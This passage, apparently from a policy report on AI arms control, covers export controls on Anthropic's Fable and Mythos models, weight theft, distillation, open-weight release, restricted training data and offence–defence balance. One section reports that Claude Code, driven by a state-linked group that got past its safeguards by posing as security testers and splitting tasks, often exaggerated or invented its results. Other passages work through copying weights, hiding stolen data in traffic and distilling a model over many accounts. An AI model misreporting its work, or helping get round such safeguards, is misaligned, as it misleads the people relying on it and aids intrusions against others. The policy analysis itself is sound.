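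Commerce has much clearer authority over a model's weights than over its remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have wanted to control. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and almost nobody else. Dangerous answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled information. Remote use is the hardest to fit under export law, since the United States has not traditionally treated foreign use of online software as an export.

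Fable customers send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that businesses have relied on to treat such use as outside the export rules. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that access is equivalent to handing over the model, because a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy (distillation). It finds this unconvincing, since engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that a computer runs, and the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

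Congress was already considering a bill on remote use, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote suggests that most members thought BIS lacked the power to control remote use. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the House version could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models, while the Senate's text covers only rented computing infrastructure. BIS partly avoided this problem in its November rule on rented chips by requiring a licence for the chips themselves, but a model used over the internet has no such physical item to license.

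In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process legally required before controlling an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said that export control letters of this kind do not need one. His explanation resolves the question for the military intelligence power, but not obviously for the emerging technology power. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

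### The earlier control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took the opposite approach to the June letter, controlling model weights but not remote use. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mainly covered chips, but it also added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the requirement applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule cited assessments that such models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

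Two features would have weakened the rule. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, so they would have fallen below the threshold. The rule also exempted open-weight models, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them for everyone without one. Few companies would release their best model just to avoid a licence, but the exemption left the least reversible form of sharing uncontrolled.

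Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule and planned to rescind it, and many accounts date the rule's end to that month. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. So a control on weights was still in effect when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although his department had told its staff to ignore it. BIS formally removed that control, along with most of the rule, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

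### What a developer can take back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because customers had only ever received its answers. Other ways of sharing a model are harder to undo.

| Way of sharing | What the recipient gets | Can the developer stop it? | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use through the company's servers | Answers, with safeguards | Yes, within hours | Saved answers |
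| Use by selected defenders | Answers, with fewer safeguards | Yes, one partner at a time | Knowledge of software flaws and how to exploit them |
| Use by allied governments and evaluators | Answers, and sometimes details of the safeguards | Yes, if the weights stay with the developer | Test results and any jailbreaks found |
| Transfer of weights | The whole model | Only if the recipient cooperates | A working copy |
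| Open release | The whole model, for anyone | No | Any number of copies |

Project Glasswing keeps the weights with Anthropic, so the company can remove a partner that misuses Mythos, but that partner would still know about any flaws the model had already found. The June exemption added government approval, with Commerce deciding which organisations could use Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing access for other domestic and foreign partners. A foreign company left off the list may run the same vulnerable software as an American company on it.

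Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As written, the June letter also barred the institute's foreign staff from using the model. An agreement that relies on evaluators from several countries would have to protect their access during a dispute, when their findings matter most.

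Evaluators can learn a lot from a model's answers alone, but they may need the weights to train it further and bring out hidden abilities. They could do this in a sealed room at the developer's site, like the one Cankaya proposes. A developer could also lend encrypted weights that run only inside approved chips and stop working when permission expires. The transfer would then be reversible unless someone broke the chips' protection, which a state that physically held the chips might eventually do.

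Without such protection, copying the weights is quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. The copying time is

time = file size in bits ÷ link speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a link of 10 gigabits a second moves it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A link of one gigabit a second, which many homes have, takes a little over two hours. Storing each weight in half a byte halves both times, often with little loss of accuracy.

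A developer can make theft much slower by limiting outgoing data, which customs officers could not do at a border. Suppose a service sends 100 million answers a day of 4 kilobytes each, or 400 gigabytes. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic would move 4 gigabytes a day and need 250 days to take a terabyte. This gives the security team time to notice, provided that it monitors every outgoing connection and nobody walks out with a drive.

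### Copying a model through its answers

Someone with access to a model can copy some of its abilities without obtaining its weights. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model can have a different design from the first.

Suppose a developer wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes of text, which is 0.4% of the size of the terabyte model. Spread over 1,000 accounts and 50 days, it comes to 20 questions per account per day, which could pass for ordinary use. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so teaching these answers to an existing model with 30 billion weights would take

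6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP

Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed would finish in about eight hours. The MIRI draft treaty requires approval only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, more than 50 times the computation this would use, so its inspectors would have no reason to look for a job this small.

The copy would fall short of the original because it learns only what the questions draw out and depends on the quality of the developer's starting model. Safeguards further limit what can be copied, since a distiller cannot collect attack code that Fable refuses to write. Companies can also limit accounts, check customers' identities and look for coordinated questioning. Anthropic bars use from within China, but it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by systematic questioning, as Harvard Law Review notes.

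An agreed ban on distillation would be very hard to verify by inspecting the student model's training data, because answers from another model look like any other text. The supplier's own records provide better evidence. Rival suppliers could agree to verify large customers and warn each other about suspicious accounts, though American companies would have to believe that Beijing wanted to stop a practice that helps Chinese developers. Cutting off an account stops further copying but doesn't remove what the student model has already learned.

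### Supplier clubs and Atoms for Peace

Governments have tried two broad approaches to sharing dangerous technology. In a supplier club, the countries that can make the technology agree on what to withhold. Under an arrangement like Atoms for Peace, suppliers offer it to other countries that promise to limit how they use it and accept inspections.

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in December 1953. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, and the proposal led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. Atoms for Peace spread useful technology and helped make inspection a normal condition of nuclear trade, but early safeguards were weak. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used American heavy water.

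The Nuclear Suppliers Group was a response to that test. Its members, now 48 governments including China, keep common lists of sensitive exports and normally require the buyer to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western-aligned governments announced in 1987, has a numerical threshold. Its 35 members have a strong presumption against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Neither group's guidelines are legally binding, and each government issues its own licences. But members try not to undercut each other, so if one refuses a sale, the others consult it before making the same sale.

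A club for advanced AI could start with very few members, because only a few countries have developers near the frontier. It could use a similar rule, so that a buyer refused by an American company could not go to a French or Chinese one instead. The hard part would be setting the threshold, because a model can change more after export than a missile can. A missile's range changes little, but a developer can give a model new abilities through further training and can also remove its safeguards.

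AI also allows a safer version of Atoms for Peace. A country that receives a reactor controls it, but an AI supplier can let others use a model while keeping the weights at home, much as a country can sell electricity to its neighbour without giving it a power station. The drawback for the recipient is that the supplier can cut off access, as happened to Anthropic's customers abroad on 12 June.

Suppose that a foreign model is worth *V* a year to a country, its own weaker model is worth *W* after costs, and a cut-off costs *L* and has a probability of *q* each year. The country should rely on the foreign model only if

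*V* − *qL* > *W*

If *V* is 10, *W* is 7 and *L* is 20, *q* must stay below 0.15. A country that expects a cut-off more often than about once in seven years should build its own model, and may then share it with others. A supplier therefore has a reason to limit its freedom to withdraw access. It could lower *q* by promising notice, published evidence and an appeal, and lower *L* by giving customers time to move to another model.

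An agreed regime could combine the two approaches. Members would get ordinary use of each other's models under those promises. Defenders in every member country could apply for stronger models, and evaluators from several countries would test those models before release. A supplier could suspend access at once in an emergency, but would have to justify doing so to a joint panel within days. Suppliers would notify each other before transferring the weights of any model above an agreed level of ability. The regime would need a stricter rule for open release, because no panel could reverse a mistake.

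### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit what such a regime can achieve. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If Anthropic's tests are right, switching off Fable did not stop anyone from producing the one exploit in Amazon's report. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released the weights of V4 Pro in 2026. Mistral in France and Google and Nvidia in the United States also publish the weights of some of their models, so a group of countries that excluded China would still have to persuade its own companies to withhold theirs.

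The controls on Fable would have achieved more if it had abilities that no downloadable model could match. If the nearest Chinese company needs about six months to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimate, withholding a dangerous new ability might give defenders that long to repair their software before someone published a comparable model. If China agreed to delay publication by another three months, defenders would have nine months. Such an agreement seems more realistic than a permanent ban on open release, and outsiders would notice a violation as soon as the weights appeared online.

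Even a short delay in publishing weights would disadvantage Chinese developers. Published weights let foreign customers run a model on their own chips, which helps companies that lack enough chips to serve those customers themselves. Washington would have to offer something in return, perhaps access to American models or chips.

There are strong arguments for openness. A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data private, adapt the model to a local language and keep using it even after a foreign government restricts access. Small organisations can use open models for defence without getting onto an approved list. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, and research on verification, such as Cankaya's replay tests, already depends on this. Open release also prevents a few companies or governments from controlling everyone else's access.

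These benefits are easiest to defend when a model adds little to what attackers can already do. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate jailbreaks first by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, then by how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others can find the technique. An agreement could use similar criteria before an open release, but testers should assume that somebody will remove a downloadable model's safeguards.

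Much of Fable's protection came from classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers alongside the model. Anyone with the weights could leave the classifiers out and train the model to stop refusing. Since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, publishing Fable's weights would have given attackers something close to Mythos. Anthropic was able to improve the classifier for every user at once, but it could not have updated copies on other people's machines.

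### China's offer

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. His offer resembled Atoms for Peace more than a supplier club. Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models, partly so that American ones would become global standards. Both governments then saw wide sharing as a way to gain influence.

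Li's proposal would appeal to countries that have no say in an American licence list. But it set no capability threshold above which members would withhold a model's weights, and it did not provide for inspections. Atoms for Peace, by contrast, included a plan for an international agency to oversee nuclear material. A World AI Cooperation Organization could begin more modestly, with a shared test that members run before publishing weights and a duty to warn each other when a model fails it. The United States would have little reason to trust the results unless its own evaluators took part, and China would likewise have little reason to trust tests run only by Americans and their allies.

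## Restrictions on biological, personal and battlefield datasets

Governments cannot recall model weights once they are published, so they might try to withhold training data instead. This would not work for ordinary text, but states and scientists already restrict some data about dangerous pathogens, private citizens and ongoing wars.

### Grading pathogen data by hazard

In biology, data may be a better target for restrictions than compute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models and finds that progress seems to depend more on good data than on computing power. Training took between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP for the models whose developers reported enough to estimate compute. Even the MIRI draft treaty, which has the lowest cap proposed, would ban almost none of these runs.

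More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on the most hazardous biological data, following a conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

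| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who used what |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users prove their identity |
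| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural strains | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, though nobody has yet used such an environment for very large training runs. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained there would also stay inside the environment.

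The controls would apply only to new data. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) points out that nobody can recall hazardous data once they are on the open web. An independent board would write the American rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the scheme can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

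One objection is that the controls could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the early months of the pandemic, when researchers everywhere needed data on the virus. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, but officials may not recognise the outbreak in its first weeks.

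The levels also assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous as training data than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genes, but some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, so the assumption could prove wrong. If larger models can do this reliably, the sequences at BDL-1 would need much stricter protection, but many of them have been public for years.

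### Leaving data out

A few developers have voluntarily left some biological data out of their models' training. Evo 2, a DNA model from Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, learned from about 9 trillion units of genetic code. Its developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, also omits many viral sequences.

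Epoch AI found documented safeguards of any kind for only 1.4% of biology models other than the leading general-purpose language models. Developers also differ on which data are too risky to train on. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses, whose developers judged the risk low partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. That judgement may be sound, but nobody outside the project had to agree with it.

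Three studies have tested whether removing certain data from training prevents a model from gaining the related ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on text without documents about hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed documents containing listed keywords, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a second model to identify and keep harmless documents that contained the keywords. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the unfiltered models on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on everything else.

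Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed either individual medical words and phrases or whole medical documents. With words and phrases removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. In both cases, the gap in compute grew with model size.

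Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in biology. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Larger models are normally better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Without viral data, the models made 99% of the usual gain from increased size for other proteins but only 36% for viral ones, though the second figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. They trained each model only once and measured skill at prediction, which is not a direct measure of the ability to cause harm.

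The studies seem to disagree about how long the effect of filtering lasts, mostly because they use different standards. O'Brien and colleagues call their filtered models resistant to tampering because they withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with earlier safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "not durable" because further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance with modest resources. They think the safeguard on the language models would also be easy to undo for someone with the right data and some skill. Earlier safeguards were so weak that filtering can far outperform them and still not stop a determined user.

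Users can also get around filtering without retraining the model. The filtered language models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the question. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents that search for information and use biological software could help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out.

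When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the model lost ability mostly on those groups and did not infer the missing material from the rest. This is the most useful result for arms control because it means that someone who wants the ability back needs the data. If the sequences are public, leaving them out of a model only adds a step for the user. Keeping a new dataset private, however, could deny the ability to everyone who lacks a laboratory to recreate it.

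### Counting people instead of files

Governments restrict transfers of personal data mainly because a rival could use the data to find, blackmail or impersonate people, but also because they worry about what AI could extract from large collections. The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, limits transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people tied to them. The limits are based on the number of Americans whose data one US party passes to one foreign party in any 12 months.

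| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

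If a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Removing names or encrypting the data does not change the count, since a capable state might reverse either. Location data for certain government sites and data marketed as being about government staff are restricted in any amount.

Above the thresholds, the programme bans sales of data and any deal that gives access to bulk genomic or similar molecular data. It allows other contracts with suppliers, employees and investors if the company follows federal security requirements. Companies that rely on this exception must check whom they deal with, keep records for ten years and undergo an annual audit. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The exemptions include some for federally funded research and clinical trials.

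The rule also covers models that can reproduce restricted data they were trained on. In one of its examples, a chatbot trained on bulk health data can repeat those data to its users. A US company that knows this and sells a Chinese customer access to the chatbot has made a prohibited transfer, even without handing over a file of records. The example would not apply to a chatbot that learned from the same records but could not repeat them. The programme is meant to protect the records and does little to restrict abilities learned from them.

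Counting separately for each pair of companies also leaves a gap like the one in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. A buyer could get 90 genomes from each of 50 American sellers, 4,500 in all, without any seller reaching 100. The programme forbids deliberate evasion, but that ban does not cover sellers who do not know about each other.

China restricts foreign access to the same kind of data. Under its rules on human genetic resources, foreign organisations and the institutions they control may not collect or store Chinese genetic samples or take them abroad. They can study the samples only with a Chinese partner and official permission. Chinese institutions must pass a security review before giving foreigners sequencing data on more than 500 people, and so must anyone sharing data on important family lines or particular regions. Fines can reach 10 million yuan, or more if the violator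 made a large profit. In 2015 China's science ministry penalised a subsidiary of the genomics company BGI for sending genetic information abroad over the internet without permission.

China has a separate system for personal data in general. A company needs a government security assessment if it sends abroad data on more than a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive data on 10,000. Smaller transfers may need a standard contract or certification. Sending any amount of "important data", which the authorities define sector by sector, also requires an assessment. China therefore relies more on prior approval than the United States, which relies more on companies to police themselves under threat of prosecution.

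The United States and China set these rules without negotiating with each other. The US rule starts at 100 genomes and the Chinese rule at 500. Each government enforces its rule on people within its own reach, so neither needed inspectors in the other country. Neither system covers theft. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from a government personnel agency.

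### Combat data behind a locked door

Ukraine has a dataset that no country at peace could collect. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors along the front have recorded tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, and the defence ministry uses the images to train models that recognise targets. According to ministry figures reported by Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, these systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

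Ukraine first opened its battlefield data to its own companies. In January 2026 it introduced the Dataroom, a secure environment built with the American software company Palantir, where Ukrainian firms can train and test their models (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). On 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner in a second platform, Avengers AI Labs. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence companies may train models there on 5 million frames of combat footage, but the data stay inside Ukraine's protected system.

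Five million frames would make only 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage, or about 54 billion frames. The smaller collection is probably more useful per frame, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical and someone has to label what each image shows before a model can learn to recognise it. The comparison also suggests that Ukraine's platforms hold only part of the war's footage, and both armies post drone videos online every day.

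Ukraine keeps the frames, so it can end a company's access without asking for data back, and it has something to offer in exchange for British technology. It has less control over what a model learns from them, because the models are useful only if they leave the platform and fly on drones. A Russian engineer who recovered a crashed drone might be able to copy the model's weights unless the maker had encrypted them well. Ukraine can accept this risk because the data lose value quickly as both armies change their equipment and camouflage.

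None of this limits military AI, because Ukraine is sharing data with an ally to strengthen both, and Russia has battlefield footage of its own. The platform matters for arms control because it is a working example of the secure environment that Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data. It shows that a government will let foreign companies train on its most sensitive data if it doesn't have to hand the data over.

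### Proving what a model learned from

To enforce a rule against training on certain data, inspectors need evidence of what data a developer used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call this evidence a proof of training data. The developer gives an inspector a full training record, and the inspector tests whether the listed data produced the model. Shavit's scheme for chips needs the same kind of record.

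They added two checks to re-running parts of the record. The first fixes in advance the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of its data, so that a developer can't search for a starting point that hides something. The second uses the fact that models briefly remember recent examples better than they will later. For each example that the developer claims to have used between two saved copies of the model, the inspector calculates

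memory gain = fall in loss on the example − average fall in loss on similar unused text

Suppose the loss on a claimed document falls from 2.50 to 2.38 between the two copies of the model, while the loss on unused text falls from 2.50 to 2.48. The memory gain is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, which suggests that the model was trained on the document. If the gain is around zero for many claimed documents, the developer probably trained on something else. This check takes much less computation than repeating the training, and it detected a range of attempted deceptions in tests on small language models, including GPT-2.

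The method is better at detecting data that a developer falsely claims to have used than data the developer used but did not declare. Verifying a ban on a dataset requires detecting undeclared data. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens in 5 million steps, and 50 of those steps secretly use a forbidden collection of 100 million tokens. An inspector who re-runs 300 steps at random has a 0.3% chance of hitting one of the 50. The odds improve if the inspector concentrates on the end of training, where a small dataset has the most effect, but a developer can also train the model on the forbidden data after the inspection.

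Later work has tried to replace the inspector's access with cryptography. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen (2024), a system that proves a model was trained on a committed dataset without revealing either. For an image model with 10 million weights, the proof took about 15 minutes per training step, so a million steps would take more than 28 years on the same equipment. Someone would still have to check that the committed dataset contains nothing forbidden.

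In a sealed room like Cankaya's, an inspector could search the data for forbidden material. Comparing hashes would not be enough, since a developer could defeat it by changing one letter in each document. The search would also have to recognise near copies, translations and summaries, and checking for each of these makes false alarms more likely.

### Looking for traces in a finished model

If a developer keeps no records or refuses to share them, inspectors can test the model itself. They might check whether it predicts a particular document unusually well, which would suggest that the document was in its training data. Duan and colleagues tried several such tests in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that they usually did little better than guessing. Detection is difficult because a large model is trained on most documents only once or a few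 times among billions, and a document outside the training data may closely resemble many in it.

Testing a whole dataset works better because small signals add up. Suppose training on a document lowers its loss by only 0.02 of the normal variation between documents. Averaged over *n* documents, the signal stands out from the noise by

0.02 × √*n*

standard errors. With 100 documents that is 0.2, which means nothing. With 22,500 it is 3, which chance alone would produce about once in 700 tests. Maini and colleagues used this approach in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). It needs a second set of documents from the same source that the developer certainly never used, and a rival could dispute whether the two sets really match.

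Inspectors could also try to make the model repeat its training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests this on Evo 2, in 304 runs with DNA from plasmids and viruses that infect bacteria. The tester supplies the start of a sequence and checks whether the model continues it as in the training data. Success varied with conditions such as the length of the opening. Repeating a long and unusual sequence is good evidence that the model trained on it, but the inspector learns very little if the model fails to repeat it. Results for a sequence shared by many related organisms prove nothing either way.

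Owners can plant decoys in their data to make it easier to recognise, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for pathogen data. An owner could write 1,000 versions of a fake record and put one, chosen at random, in the dataset. If a suspect model predicts that version better than the other 999, the chance of a coincidence is one in 1,000. If this happens with three such decoys, the chance falls to one in a billion. The method does not work on data that a rival collected itself, but it could help Ukraine show that someone had trained on stolen frames, provided the thief did not find and delete the decoys.

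### Data that a machine made

Synthetic data, which are generated by a model or simulation, weaken these tests further. A developer could use one model to rewrite a forbidden dataset, then train a second model on the new version. As in distillation, the second model would learn much of the content without training on any original record or decoy.

Controls on biological data can cover what the data reveal, whatever their origin. BDL-1 in the Biosecurity Data Levels, for example, includes both computer-predicted and laboratory-measured protein structures. Such a rule is harder to enforce for predicted structures, because anyone with the sequences and a prediction program can produce them at home, while laboratory measurements involve purchases, staff and samples that can be traced.

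The extent to which synthetic data can replace a restricted dataset depends on what people already know. A simulator can draw a known tank from every angle in any weather, so simulated images can replace some of Ukraine's battlefield images. But it can't show a new form of camouflage that nobody outside the front has seen. Synthetic data also can't reliably supply the result of an experiment that nobody has done, unless biological models become good enough to predict it. Artificial patient records can train a medical model, but they can't be used to blackmail a real official.

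Poor synthetic data can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their models trained on filtered data by also training them on deliberately false documents about hazardous biology. This did not help, and the models often scored higher on the questions they were supposed to fail, perhaps because the documents exposed them to the subject.

### Which datasets are worth trying to control

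New measurements of how dangerous pathogens behave are the best candidate for restriction. They are costly, require specialised laboratories and have few legitimate users, and a leak could harm every country. They are also scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), summarising a report by the US National Academies, notes that good biological datasets hardly exist outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Published viral sequences may be just as hazardous in some uses, but it is too late to withhold them.

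Personal data are costly to gather in bulk but easy to copy, and hospitals, advertisers and phone companies all hold them. Controls can stop open sales and create records that prosecutors can use, but they are unlikely to stop an intelligence service that is prepared to steal the data. Battlefield data are scarce enough for their owner to guard, but two enemies each have their own supply, and neither would give it up.

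Even with pathogen data, an agreement would mainly guard against third parties. Washington and Beijing could make the most hazardous new data harder for a terrorist group to get by adopting the same levels, keeping that data in secure environments and letting each other audit the access logs. These measures would not reveal whether either government was collecting such data in a secret laboratory. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that datasets under state control already leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. Stricter secrecy would add to that doubt, and the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors to resolve it.

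## AI-found software flaws and the balance of attack and defence

A list of unknown flaws in popular software is another dataset that a government might keep secret. Whoever holds it can break into other people's computers until others find and fix the flaws. AI models now find thousands of such flaws. How much states would be willing to give up in an agreement depends partly on whether this helps attackers or defenders more.

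### Forts, tanks and secret flaws

The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that states arm less when defence is easier than attack, and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

When defence is easier, rivals react less strongly to each other's arms. If each state can offset a dollar of its rival's arms with 50 cents of its own, a $100 million increase by one side leads the other to add $50 million, then the first to add $25 million, and the total added by both sides levels off at about $200 million. If the offset costs $1.20, each response is larger than the last and the race continues. The balance also matters in a crisis, because governments hurry to strike first if they think attack has the advantage. Europe's leaders thought so in 1914, but trenches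 and machine guns favoured defenders.

Forts cannot be used to invade, so a state can build them to protect itself without threatening its neighbours. If offensive weapons look different from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, get warning when a neighbour prepares to attack, and agree to ban the weapons attackers need. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

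| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | States may still find compatible ways to be secure |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but gives warning | Doubly stable |

Some later theorists doubt that a greater advantage for the attacker is always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are large. With a greater advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

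Jervis thought that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret software flaw depends on surprise, since attackers can no longer use it once the defender repairs it. The repair, called a patch, is more of a defensive measure, like a fort. But publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then target anyone who has not installed the patch.

### Counting the flaws that remain

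Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. If both search at random, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (1 − *D* ÷ *N*)

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender does not know about. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, and if each finds 90, it is back to 9. Better tools therefore help the attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws, and later help the defender, who runs out of flaws to miss.

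This formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If the defender patches only a share *m* of the flaws it finds, the attacker has *A* × (1 − *m* × *D* ÷ *N*) usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders patch all they find | If they patch half | If they patch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
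| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

As both sides get better at finding software flaws, defenders eventually benefit only if they patch more than half of the flaws they find. If they patch less, each improvement helps the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that two sides with similar tools may find the same flaws, which favours the defender. They also assume in their model that nobody introduces new flaws. Real developers do so constantly, so defenders have to find and fix flaws faster than developers add them.

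### An espionage campaign against 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. In a typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an attack. A human then took two to ten minutes to review and approve it.

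The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. Dodge and Hochberg put the number at about four in a passage that they say Claude largely wrote. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. The campaign shows that AI let a small team attack many targets at once, but not that a larger share of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could see the operation because Claude ran on its servers. A group running an open-weight model on its own chips would have left no record on the developer's servers.

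### Thousands of findings and 629 patches

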